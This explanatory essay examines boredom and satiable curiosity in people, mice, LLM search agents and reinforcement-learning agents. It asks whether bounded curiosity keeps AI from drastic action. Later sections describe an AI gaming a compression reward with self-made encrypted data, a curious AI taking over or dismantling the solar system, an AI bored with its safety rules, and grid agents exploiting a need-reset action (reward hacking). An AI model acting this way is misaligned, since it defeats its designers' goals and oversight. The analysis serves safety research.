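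When the researchers told the agents how many actions they had, the three smallest models mostly waited until their last action to answer. Given 16 actions instead of eight, they typically answered on the sixteenth and were no more successful. Telling agents they could answer from memory barely affected two of these models, but it made Qwen3-8B answer too early. On 55% of the questions where the source recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered before it had seen any genuine result.

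The rule in the table was to answer after five useless results in a row. When the researchers wrote it into the prompt, only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it, and only partly. Showing the smaller models their running count didn't make them act on it either, so losing track of the count wasn't their only problem.

An opportunity-cost account predicts that a good alternative makes leaving easier. In another test, agents had a slower but reliable backup search tool. Both Qwen3 models usually switched to it after the first useless result, but by the fourth action Llama-3.1-8B had switched for only 17% of questions and Qwen2.5-7B for 49%. None of the four models became noticeably more likely to leave as useless results accumulated.

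The researchers then enforced the rule by allowing an agent only to answer after five "useless" judgments in a row. The positive contrasts in the table follow directly from this design, so the change in success rate is more informative. Average success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. For Claude Sonnet 5, success on a source that failed throughout rose from 40% to 51%, but its average gain across all conditions was not statistically significant. The three smallest models did worse when the rule used random signals instead of the agents' judgments, so the judgments were useful.

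An agent can therefore recognise that a source is useless without being moved to leave it. The agents judged the source accurately enough to guide the decision, but most didn't act on their repeated judgments. In people, boredom might link judgment to action, because it is unpleasant and tends to grow while they stay. It doesn't always succeed, since some boredom-prone people know they should do something else but don't start.

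Longer reasoning didn't reliably help agents stop at the right time. When Qwen3-32B reasoned at length before acting, it answered from memory on 97% of questions with a failing source, up from 11%. But it also answered before seeing any genuine result on 47% of questions where the source recovered after two failures. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that partly followed the evidence without help, so stronger models may have less of this problem. The failures in these tests were artificial. When Zhang and colleagues instead used irrelevant paragraphs on the right topic, the agents recognised them less reliably and still rarely stopped.

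Giving up after five useless results can be too early. Zhang and colleagues chose that limit for sources that recovered after at most three failures. When a source recovered only after five, enforcing the limit lowered Qwen3-8B's success rate by 21 percentage points and Qwen3-32B's by 14, because the models had to answer just before the search tool started working again.

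## What bored people and animals do next

The language-model agents in the previous section could do little except keep searching or answer. Bored people usually have more choices. In several experiments, people with nothing interesting to do gave themselves electric shocks, which suggests that boredom prompts new behaviour as well as making people stop what they were doing.

### Alone with a shock button

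In *Just think*, Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (2014) left people alone with only their thoughts to entertain them. In one of their 11 studies, 55 students first tried an electric shock and said how much of $5 they would pay to avoid or repeat it. They then spent 15 minutes alone with a button that would repeat the shock. The researchers stressed that pressing it was optional.

The main analysis covered the 42 students who had said they would pay to avoid another shock. Twelve of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once. Most of them pressed the button only once or twice, but one man pressed it 190 times. The researchers concluded that many people found being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant that it drove them to shock themselves.

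Fox, Thompson and colleagues disagreed in *Is thinking really aversive?* (2014). On average, the students had rated the shock as only slightly unpleasant and the time alone as somewhat enjoyable. Of the 18 who shocked themselves, 14 said they were curious about the shock or its effects, and only four mentioned boredom.

In *Would you fund this movie?*, Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied that these students already knew what the shock felt like. One had wanted to see whether it would hurt as much the second time, which seems an unlikely choice for someone who was enjoying their thoughts. Wilson and colleagues also noted that people often make up reasons for their behaviour afterwards, and that the enjoyment ratings covered the whole 15 minutes, including any relief the shocks provided.

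The study can't settle the argument because it didn't give anyone both the button and something interesting to do. We therefore can't tell how many people would have pressed the button even if they hadn't been bored.

### Monotony compared with sadness and anger

In a 2015 study by Remco Havermans and colleagues, thirty people watched a documentary for an hour in one session and a single clip from it, repeated for an hour, in another. They gave themselves shocks more readily during the repeated clip. In a parallel experiment with chocolate instead of shocks, people ate more during the repeated clip, so monotony also increased their interest in something pleasant.

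Chantal Nederkoorn and colleagues then tested whether any bad mood would have the same effect. They randomly assigned 69 students to watch a boring, sad or neutral film for an hour. The boring film was an 83-second clip of table tennis played on a loop, according to PsyPost. Bored students gave themselves more and stronger shocks than either other group, while sadness had no effect.

Curiosity about the shock can't easily explain these differences, because everyone had the same opportunity to satisfy it. But a sad film can hold attention, so the students watching it may have had less reason to look for something else to do. The experiment shows that monotony has an effect that sadness lacks, but not that the unpleasant feeling of boredom causes it. Being shown the same clip for an hour with a shock button at hand may also have led the students to guess what the researchers expected. The British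 Psychological Society notes that the researchers acknowledged their sample was small and non-clinical.

Researchers at Maastricht University later ran a larger experiment with 146 people, comparing a repeated clip with a documentary and a film chosen to make people angry. Boredom increased the number of shocks only among people who had ever deliberately injured themselves. This result appeared only after the researchers reduced or removed three extreme values, and the boredom group happened to contain more of these people. Among those who used the shocks, bored people chose stronger ones, relative to their own pain threshold, than people watching the documentary. The difference between the bored and angry groups was not statistically significant.

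### A choice of shocks

If people shock themselves to escape from their thoughts, they should choose the mildest shock that distracts them. Eder, Maas and colleagues tested this prediction in four experiments (*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, 2022). They adjusted the familiar shock until each person found it slightly painful, then increased it by 30%.

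| Experiment | People | Buttons | Shocked themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | Familiar, weaker, stronger and random shocks | 89% |
| 2 | 59 | The same, after trying each one | 80% |
| 3 | 34 | No shock, and weaker, familiar and stronger shocks | 88% |
| 4 | 91 | Familiar shock only | 59% |

The original result therefore replicated, with even higher rates. In the third experiment, people pressed the button for a weaker shock more often than the buttons for stronger ones, but most still tried painful shocks when a harmless button was available. In the fourth, whether prompts reminded people of pleasant or unpleasant thoughts made no reliable difference to how many shocked themselves.

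Eder and colleagues suggest that people were curious about the shocks and about how much they could endure, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. They report that significantly fewer people shocked themselves in the second experiment, where trying the buttons beforehand should have satisfied some curiosity. However, their test result matches a calculation that treats the first experiment's 89% as exact. If both percentages can vary by chance, a fall this large would occur about one time in ten even with no real difference between the experiments. The typical number of shocks also rose, from 10 to 22. Eder told PsyPost (2022) that the design was not a fair test of the curiosity explanation.

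Boredom doesn't explain the results well either. People who were more bored gave themselves more shocks in the first experiment, but not reliably in the others. In the two experiments that recorded timing, people pressed the buttons most in the first few minutes, whereas boredom should have grown as they waited. But these people weren't very bored, with average ratings just below the midpoint of a nine-point scale in the first three experiments, so the results are weak evidence of what someone would do during an hour of the same table tennis clip.

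The presence of the buttons may also have encouraged people to press them. In the last two experiments, Eder and colleagues asked people whether they had understood that pressing was optional, and excluded the five who had not. Others may have understood the instruction and still felt they were supposed to try the equipment.

### When something better is available

Someone who can choose only between a shock and nothing may choose the shock without preferring unpleasant things. In another experiment at Maastricht University, 129 students had a pleasant alternative. For 15 minutes, they typed the same word repeatedly, described their journey to university or wrote about something that had made them angry. Meanwhile, they could press one key to hear a pig scream and another to hear birds sing.

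Bored students played the pig more often than the other groups, so having an alternative didn't remove the effect. But they played the birds far more. The reported averages imply about 8 pig sounds and 22 bird sounds per bored student, compared with 2 and 9 per student describing their journey. The pig's share of sounds rose only from about 21% to 25%, and it was highest among angry students, at about 38%. Boredom seems to have made the students want more sounds in general. Typing one word also leaves more attention for pressing other keys than writing a story does.

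Trudel and colleagues cite an experiment by Shane Bench and Heather Lench as evidence that boredom leads people to view more unpleasant pictures. Descriptions of the experiment differ on whether the alternatives were neutral pictures that people had already seen several times or pleasant pictures. If they were familiar neutral pictures, people might have chosen the unpleasant ones because they were new. Choosing unpleasant pictures over pleasant ones would be more surprising, but novelty could explain that too if people had already seen many pleasant pictures.

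Stefan Pfattheicher and colleagues found that boredom also increased harmful behaviour towards other people. But when participants could do something kind as well, boredom had this effect only on those with strong sadistic tendencies. Boredom may therefore make people look for something to do, while their character and their options influence whether they choose cruelty.

Trudel and colleagues cite several studies that link boredom to risk-taking and one that casts doubt on the link. They suggest that a bored person may make a risky choice because it offers something different, even if it goes against the person's long-term interests. If so, bored people could take risks without liking risk itself.

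### Mice that sought puffs of air

Experiments on mice are useful here because mice are unlikely to do something because they think a psychologist wants them to. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release precedes actively sought aversive stimuli in mice*, Yawata, Shikano and colleagues (2023) put 23 male mice in a small chamber with a hole that triggered a puff of air to the face when a mouse poked its nose in. Other mice had learned to avoid such puffs. Each mouse spent two 15-minute sessions in the chamber when it was empty and two when it contained a ladder and a seesaw. On average, the mice poked the hole 2.1 times as often when the chamber was empty.

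The mice might have poked less when they had toys only because the toys kept them busy. To check this, the researchers tested ten mice with a hole that produced no puff. These mice also poked more when the chamber was empty, but the relative increase was smaller. In another test, five mice could choose between a hole with a puff and one without. They made a larger share of their pokes at the hole with the puff when there were no toys. This is better evidence that the mice wanted the puff, though the group was very small.

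The puff still deterred the mice, since they poked more overall when none followed. Like the mink that approached an air puff sooner if they lived in bare cages, these mice may have been more willing to tolerate something unpleasant for stimulation. Unlike the people in Eder and colleagues' experiments, the mice in the empty chamber poked more as the session went on, which fits a growing wish for stimulation better than quickly satisfied curiosity.

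Yawata and colleagues also measured dopamine in the ventral striatum, a region involved in motivation, in eight mice:

- When the mice received a puff they had not sought, dopamine rose briefly and then fell below its starting level. The researchers interpret the fall as a sign that the puff was unpleasant.
- When the mice sought the puff, dopamine rose before and during the poke, and by more than it did with an unsought puff. It then fell by a similar amount.
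- When poking produced no puff, dopamine did not change reliably.

The researchers conclude that *anticipating* the puff may have been rewarding, while the puff itself remained unpleasant. If so, an animal could seek something it doesn't enjoy. But the rise could also reflect the puff's importance to the mouse, as Kesner and colleagues suggested for dopamine bursts in general. The mice in these recordings lived alone, and restricted feeding had reduced them to 85% of their initial weight. They may therefore have been unusually motivated to seek stimulation.

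### Does boredom make people creative?

People often credit boredom with inspiring new ideas and goals, but the objections to the shock studies apply here too. Suppose people copy telephone numbers and then think of more uses for a paper cup than people who did something interesting. Boredom might have helped, but so might a mental rest or the relief of getting a better task.

Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to a dull, restful or interesting task. Judges who didn't know which task each person had done would then rate the quality of the ideas, since a longer list isn't necessarily more creative.

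Such a test would still leave people few alternatives, because a creativity experiment provides a creative task just as the shock experiments provide a button. Outside the laboratory, a bored person might pick up a phone instead. In Wilson and colleagues' studies, 32% to 54% of people admitted to breaking the rules in some of the thinking sessions, for example by using their phones or doing schoolwork.

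Daydreaming could in principle give bored people ideas without any outside task. But in Wilson and colleagues' first six studies, 89% of people said their minds had wandered at least moderately, and more than half had at least moderate difficulty concentrating. Giving people time to plan what to think about did not make the experience more enjoyable. The researchers did not measure creativity, so people may still have had good ideas during an unpleasant quarter of an hour.

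The evidence on kindness has a similar gap. Wijnand van Tilburg and Eric Igou found that boredom can increase people's intentions to help others. But people can intend to help without doing anything, whereas a person who presses a shock button has to feel the shock. A convincing study of new goals would also need to follow people long enough to see whether they acted on them.

### What boredom ends and what it starts

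A repeated film clip is a good example of an exhausted stimulus, but the people watching it could not leave. The film experiments therefore show people adding something to an activity, not boredom ending it. The students who quit the guessing game that paid best are better evidence that boredom can make people leave an exhausted source.

These experiments provide even less evidence about unlearnable sources. The closest was Eder and colleagues' random shock button, which people did not press reliably more often than the others. But it was a poor imitation of a noisy TV, because each press hurt and the shocks varied only within a narrow range.

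Boredom seems to prompt exploration rather than end it. When nothing around them was interesting, people and mice often sought stimulation, including kinds they would normally avoid.

That search can lead to a habit that persists when better options appear. In Yawata and colleagues' experiments, seven of 32 mice began poking the hole more than 2.4 times a minute, and six of them first reached that rate in the empty chamber. From then on, the seven poked it more often even when they had toys. The researchers compared dopamine before and after the change in six of the seven, and afterward they could no longer detect the fall that normally followed a puff.

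## Whether a curiosity drive that can be satisfied limits an agent

Bored people in the shock experiments could press a button, and bored mice could poke a hole. A more capable agent would have many more ways to find something new. Some could be drastic, meaning that they would change the world a great deal or be impossible to undo, such as taking a planet apart to build a scientific instrument. An agent whose curiosity can be satisfied sounds less likely to go that far. The reasoning has three steps:

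1. An agent with satiable curiosity loses interest in each thing once it has learned what it can from it.
2. Its total demand for novelty is therefore limited.
3. An agent with a limited demand for novelty has no reason to do anything drastic to get more.

Many of the bonuses in earlier sections fade as an agent learns, but an agent can lose interest in each thing and still want an unlimited number of things. Even an agent that wants only a limited amount may do something drastic to make sure it gets that amount.

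### Ten units each, without end

The second step fails for the same reason that the agent with an endless supply of red boxes could keep earning rewards. Each object pays a limited amount, but a thousand objects that pay 10 units each pay 10,000. If $B_i$ is the most that object $i$ can pay, an agent that learns $N$ objects can collect

$$R_N = B_1 + B_2 + \dots + B_N$$

The reward from each object is limited, but the total is limited only if the objects run out or new ones yield less and less. Even shrinking rewards may add up without limit. If the first object yields 10 units and each later one yields half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 20. But if the second object yields half of the first one's reward, the third yields a third of it, and so on, the total has no limit. It grows slowly, reaching about 75 after a thousand objects and 144 after a million.

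A finite world would limit how much a curious agent could learn in total, unless the agent can make new objects. Schmidhuber allowed for this when he described curiosity as the desire to "create or discover" data with regularities that the agent doesn't yet know. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, describe a cycle in which a system learns from data and then uses what it has learned to produce new data, tasks or problems. They hope that this cycle could lead to never-ending progress. The system would keep moving on to new objects because it loses interest in old ones.

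Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove, in an abstract setting, that the chance of further progress on an object falls exponentially with the time since the last breakthrough. A system could use this to decide when to give up on an object, but it doesn't limit how many objects the system takes up afterwards. The system may also have more to learn about an old object. They note that a new object can reveal structure in what the system already knows, as learning Latin can reveal patterns in familiar English words.

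The objects an agent makes for itself may not be worth learning about. At a conference in 2009, Schmidhuber proposed that the best and most moral goal for an AI was to keep getting better at compressing what it senses, and he expected such an AI to do science and make art. According to the encyclopedia entry *Unforeseen maximum*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, objected. He suggested that the AI would instead build devices that encrypt very regular streams of ones and zeros with a random secret key, and then reveal the key.

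For example, a device might encrypt a million zeros with a 256-bit key. The result looks random, so the AI needs about a million bits to store it until it learns the key. It then needs to store only the key and a short description of the method, so its compression improves by almost a million bits. The AI has learned only a random number, and the next device can use a different one. An agent that wanted as much of this reward as possible could use any amount of material.

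### Three meanings of "satisfied"

A designer could make an agent's curiosity satiable in at least three ways:

| Design | What runs out | How much novelty the agent wants | What could still make drastic action worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiation with each stimulus | Interest in one object | As much as it can find or make | A large new supply of objects |
| A general need that refills | The wish for anything new, for a while | A steady supply for as long as it runs | A shortage, or the fear of one later |
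| A lifetime cap | All reward for novelty, permanently | A fixed amount | Reaching the cap sooner or more reliably |

Most of the artificial agents described so far have some form of satiation with each stimulus. None of the robots and agents with built-in boredom had a general need like the one in the account of boredom as hunger.

The number of new objects a curious agent requires depends on how fast its need for novelty grows. If the need grows by 1 unit an hour and each new object relieves 10 units, the agent requires a new object every ten hours, or 876 a year. If the need grows three times as fast, it requires 2,628 a year. If the need doesn't grow, the agent requires only a limited number over its lifetime. But if the need grows, however slowly, an agent that runs forever will require an unlimited number.

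The agent can also come to need new objects more and more often. Trudel and colleagues suggested that intense stimulation raises the level of engagement a person needs. If something similar made each object relieve the agent's need by 1% less than the one before, the first object would last ten hours, the 101st about 3.7 hours and the 301st 29 minutes. All the objects together could never relieve more than 1,000 units, so after about six weeks the agent would have to find something more stimulating or put up with a growing need. If its sensitivity recovered during quiet periods, its demand for new objects might level off instead.

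A lifetime cap avoids this escalation, but it doesn't remove every reason for drastic action. Suppose an agent can collect at most 100 units in its lifetime. A cautious plan has a 90% chance of collecting all 100, a drastic plan has a 99% chance, and either plan collects nothing if it fails. The drastic plan yields 99 units on average and the cautious plan 90, so the agent should choose the drastic one unless something else in its goals counts against it. Once the agent has its 100 units and is sure of that, the cap removes its incentive to continue, but also its incentive to learn about anything that changes later.

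### A maximiser that never gets bored

Human boredom doesn't work like a lifetime cap on curiosity, and some people are glad of that. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky (2009) puts boredom at the top of his list of the most important human qualities, alongside sympathy and consciousness. He thinks boredom evolved because it made people explore, but that people now value a steady stream of new insights for its own sake. On this view, a civilisation that permanently satisfied its wish for novelty would lose much of what makes its future worth having.

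Yudkowsky also argues that an intelligent agent needn't share this value. Any agent has to divide its effort between looking for better methods and using the best one it knows, but boredom is only one way to do this. He imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would put a lot of effort into research at first, then shift toward making paperclips as the research turned up fewer improvements. It would repeat its most efficient method indefinitely without getting bored.

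A paperclip-making AI might look bored for a while, because it would abandon unpromising lines of research. It values knowledge only as a means. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* contrasts this with a child who loves dinosaurs and learns about them for no practical purpose. The AI's curiosity is satiable in the strongest sense, since its research eventually almost stops. Yet it could still turn a planet into paperclips, because limiting an agent's curiosity limits only what it does out of curiosity.

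How quickly an agent becomes bored also depends on what it counts as the same thing. Yudkowsky points out that people don't consider a video game level new just because its pixels are a slightly different colour, but that aliens might. An agent like these aliens could satisfy itself easily by recolouring a picture, and would have little need for anything drastic. An agent with a much broader idea of sameness would exhaust its ordinary surroundings sooner and have more reason to look further. A designer who wanted a modest agent might therefore prefer the shallower kind of curiosity, although random images can exploit it.

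Boredom could also affect the wrong things. Yudkowsky exempts activities that have to repeat, such as breathing, and very general ones, such as thinking or caring about conscious beings. In one of his examples, a scientist gets bored with changing her beliefs in response to evidence and decides to believe whatever she reads on an internet forum. It would be more serious if an AI got bored with its safety rules. That would make the agent less predictable, and the definition of satiable curiosity doesn't rule it out.

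A reader of the essay objected that many people happily repeat what works for years, as long as it keeps bringing them money and status. This may mean that people vary in how much novelty they need. The participants who kept choosing the easiest guessing game also fit the objection. The objection doesn't affect the argument about the paperclip maker, which requires only that an agent *could* be intelligent without being bored by repetition.

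### Would a curious AI keep people around?

Some people have hoped that curiosity would make a powerful AI safe. In The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), Schmidhuber says that artificial curiosity will make AIs very interested in people as long as the AIs don't understand life and civilisation. He expects that they will later be more interested in other AIs and will leave for space, where there is far more sunlight. He compares people to frogs, which still exist in large numbers although humans are much smarter.

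On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Juergen Schmidhuber describes the change more bluntly: "Once they understand it, they lose interest." He thinks this gives people some protection. But he also finds it inconceivable that the AIs won't expand, and expects them to fill the visible universe within a few multiples of its present age. So the AIs he describes still take about as drastic an action as possible after becoming bored with people.

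The protection depends on whether the AIs want anything that people need. Schmidhuber answers that almost all physical resources are beyond Earth, but Earth's materials would be the nearest ones for machines built here. He also acknowledges that humans have accidentally exterminated many species, some without knowing they existed, so human interest in those species was not what caused their extinction.

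When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he hoped to build an AI whose curiosity would be closer to permanent. He proposed a "maximally curious" AI that tries to understand the universe, and expected it to favour humanity because he thought a world with people was more interesting than one without them. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

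Scott Alexander (2023), in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, likes the idea of a curious AI but argues that curiosity can't be the whole plan. Scientists are curious about fruit flies but usually harm the ones they study. An AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might also learn more efficiently by dissecting a few thousand people and then running simulations.

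Alexander also thinks the interest would run out. Scientists have occasionally set up colonies of very happy rats, learned what happened, and gone back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. Satiable curiosity makes Musk's plan less safe, because the plan only works if the AI stays interested in people. Insatiable curiosity about people would not be much better, since an AI could pursue it by studying them in a laboratory.

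One of his examples is a direct problem for the argument from satiable curiosity. Suppose that an AI in training explores the jungles of Guatemala and the moons of Neptune, and its designers conclude that it is curious in the way they intended. But it has actually learned to want to know the nature and position of every atom in the solar system. It could satisfy that wish by destroying the solar system, because there would then be no atoms there to know about. A goal of having no unanswered questions can be satiable and still give an agent a reason to remove whatever it doesn't understand.

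The choice of formula also matters in this example. An agent rewarded for learning progress earns reward by answering questions, so an empty solar system would be worthless to it. An agent penalized for its remaining ignorance would do best in an empty solar system, where nothing is left to learn, even though both agents could explore in the same way during training.

Alexander doubts that anyone could reliably train an AI to have the intended kind of curiosity. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar point about Musk's related plan for a "truth-seeking" AI. It describes how xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after it was told not to avoid politically incorrect claims. This is evidence that instructions can have unintended effects, but it doesn't test a curiosity drive, because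 Grok had none.

### Needs that the agent can reset

A designer could use a homeostatic reward instead of relying on what an AI finds interesting. This rewards an agent for bringing its internal needs back to a target, so once the agent has enough of something, getting more brings no reward. Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö have proposed tests in small grid worlds that emphasise such bounded goals. Metoyer reports in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) that the two consider bounded goals safer because such goals reduce the incentive for extreme actions.

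Metoyer tested whether an agent could exploit a reward of this kind. In the main task, an agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It had three needs, for new views, for picking things up and for opening doors. Each need started every episode at 0.5, grew slowly up to a maximum of 1, and fell when the agent did the corresponding thing. The agent's overall drive $D$ was the sum of the squares of the three needs, and its bonus at each step was the fall in that drive:

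$$r_t^{\text{bonus}} = D_t - D_{t+1}$$

When a need grows, the drive rises and the agent receives a negative bonus. Relieving a need from 0.5 to 0 pays 0.25, letting it grow back costs 0.25, and relieving it again pays 0.25, so the agent is no better off than after the first time. Over an episode of $T$ steps, everything cancels except the drive at the start and the end:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t-D_{t+1}) = D_0-D_T \le 0.75$$

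The limit of 0.75 applies however the agent behaves, but only within one episode, and the needs return to 0.5 when the next begins. Over the 2 million steps of training, an agent whose episodes all ran the full 640 steps would have 3,125 episodes, with a combined limit of about 2,344. The limit also doesn't restrict activity, because as long as the agent's needs keep growing, it has to keep relieving them just to avoid losing the reward it has earned.

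Metoyer then gave some agents an easy way to satisfy their three needs. One of the seven available actions, which normally did nothing, reset them all to zero. Across four settings with 20 runs each, agents with the reset action learned to solve the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. In a second task, which also involved a key and a locked door, agents with the reset action succeeded in none of 20 runs, and those without it succeeded in all 20.

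This outcome didn't maximise the reward. An agent that failed the task could get a reward of at most 0.75 per episode. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task after the experiments and found that an agent could always get at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and solving the task. The trained agents received about 0.7 in the main task. Their needs stayed low throughout, and they collected 93–96% of the available bonus.

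The agents' choices stayed close to random, which doesn't support the conclusion that they had become addicted to the reset. Depending on the setting, they used the reset on 6% to 27% of steps, compared with the 14% expected from choosing among seven actions at random. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14–17%. Metoyer concludes that the agents failed to learn the task, and that how often they reset their needs depended on how fast the needs grew.

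One possible explanation is that an agent acting at random presses the reset often enough to collect most of the bonus anyway. These small, frequent rewards might then obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer presents this as an untested hypothesis. It fits the finding that most of the agents reached the goal by chance early in training, but of the 77 that could have learned from this and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task first.

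### A price on the reset

Charging for each reset restored the task. Metoyer tested this in one of the settings:

| Cost of each reset | Runs that solved the task | Typical share of steps spent on resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |
| No reset available | 20 of 20 | – |

In a simplified version of the task, an ideal agent would stop using the reset once the penalty for it exceeded about 0.011. The trained agents changed their behaviour at a penalty somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1. Metoyer had predicted in writing that most runs would still fail at a penalty of 0.1, and reports this among the 9 of 23 hypotheses that the results didn't support.

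The satiation bonus helped when agents couldn't reset their needs. Agents succeeded in 11 of 20 runs with only the task reward, in all 20 when Metoyer added the bonus, and in 1 of 20 when they could also reset their needs. These runs used a common adjustment that rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience. Without it, agents with only the task reward never learned the task, so the comparison wasn't informative.

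A penalty for using the reset works only if the designer knows about the reset and can detect its use. In the experiment, the reset was a single labelled action. A person who wants to stop feeling bored can daydream, take a drug or pick up a phone, and a capable AI might likewise have ways to satisfy its curiosity that nobody had thought to penalize.

### Faster needs and repeated pick-ups

Metoyer also varied how fast the needs grew when no reset was available. Some agents repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, because each pick-up relieved a need. This happened in no runs when needs grew by 1/160 per step or slower, but in 4 of 20 runs at 1/60, 9 of 20 at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30.

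The repeated pick-ups didn't benefit the agents, although they look like the rising demand that a fast-growing need should produce. The pick-ups kept one need low while the needs for new views and open doors stayed close to their maximum. In runs with even faster growth, these agents lost more than 1.2 units of bonus per episode. The behaviour disappeared when Metoyer stopped rescaling the learning signal, so it depended on the training method as well as on the need.

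In the second task, agents whose needs grew faster picked up the key more often early in training, with typical peaks of 8, 12 and 28 pick-ups per episode at three growth rates. By the end of training, almost all agents had stopped picking it up repeatedly and were solving the task. A fast-growing need can therefore cause repetition that an agent later unlearns.

The limit on the bonus reduced how much agents could get by repeating an event. When Metoyer replaced the needs with a fixed bonus for every event, the agents picked up the key about 297 times per episode and collected a bonus of 77, roughly a hundred times the most they could get from the homeostatic reward.

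Agents with satiable needs didn't explore better, either. Agents whose needs grew took slightly longer to first solve the task than agents whose needs stayed relieved, typically about 312,000 steps compared with 283,000. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that a growing need speeds learning by creating urgency. Metoyer then removed the needs for picking things up and opening doors, which had in effect rewarded the agents for completing parts of the task. With only the need for new views, agents succeeded in 11 of 20 runs when the need grew slowly and in none when it grew faster. Agents with a bonus for views they had rarely seen in that episode succeeded in 17.

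### Beyond the grid

The proof of the 0.75 limit holds for any agent in any environment, not just the grid, as long as the needs start at the same level and the agent loses reward when they grow. The training results are less general because they come from two simple tasks, one learning method and essentially one choice of its settings. Metoyer's software also failed to detect door openings during the first episodes of training, and nobody knows how much this changed the results.

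These experiments refute the claim that a bounded reward is automatically safe from exploitation, since a single failure is enough to do so. They provide much less evidence about drastic action, because the grid gave the agents no way to take it. The agents couldn't make new objects, damage anything that mattered or secure a supply of novelty for later. When they failed, they wandered around with their needs satisfied, which would be useless in a real system but not obviously dangerous.

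A more relevant experiment would let agents make new objects from a shared stock of material that another task also needs. Researchers could compare how much of the stock three kinds of agents use: those that become satiated with each stimulus separately, those whose curiosity is a need that returns after being met, and those whose curiosity has a lifetime cap. If the argument from satiable curiosity is right, all three should leave most of the stock unused. If the reasoning above is right, agents with only stimulus satiation would instead use as much as they could.
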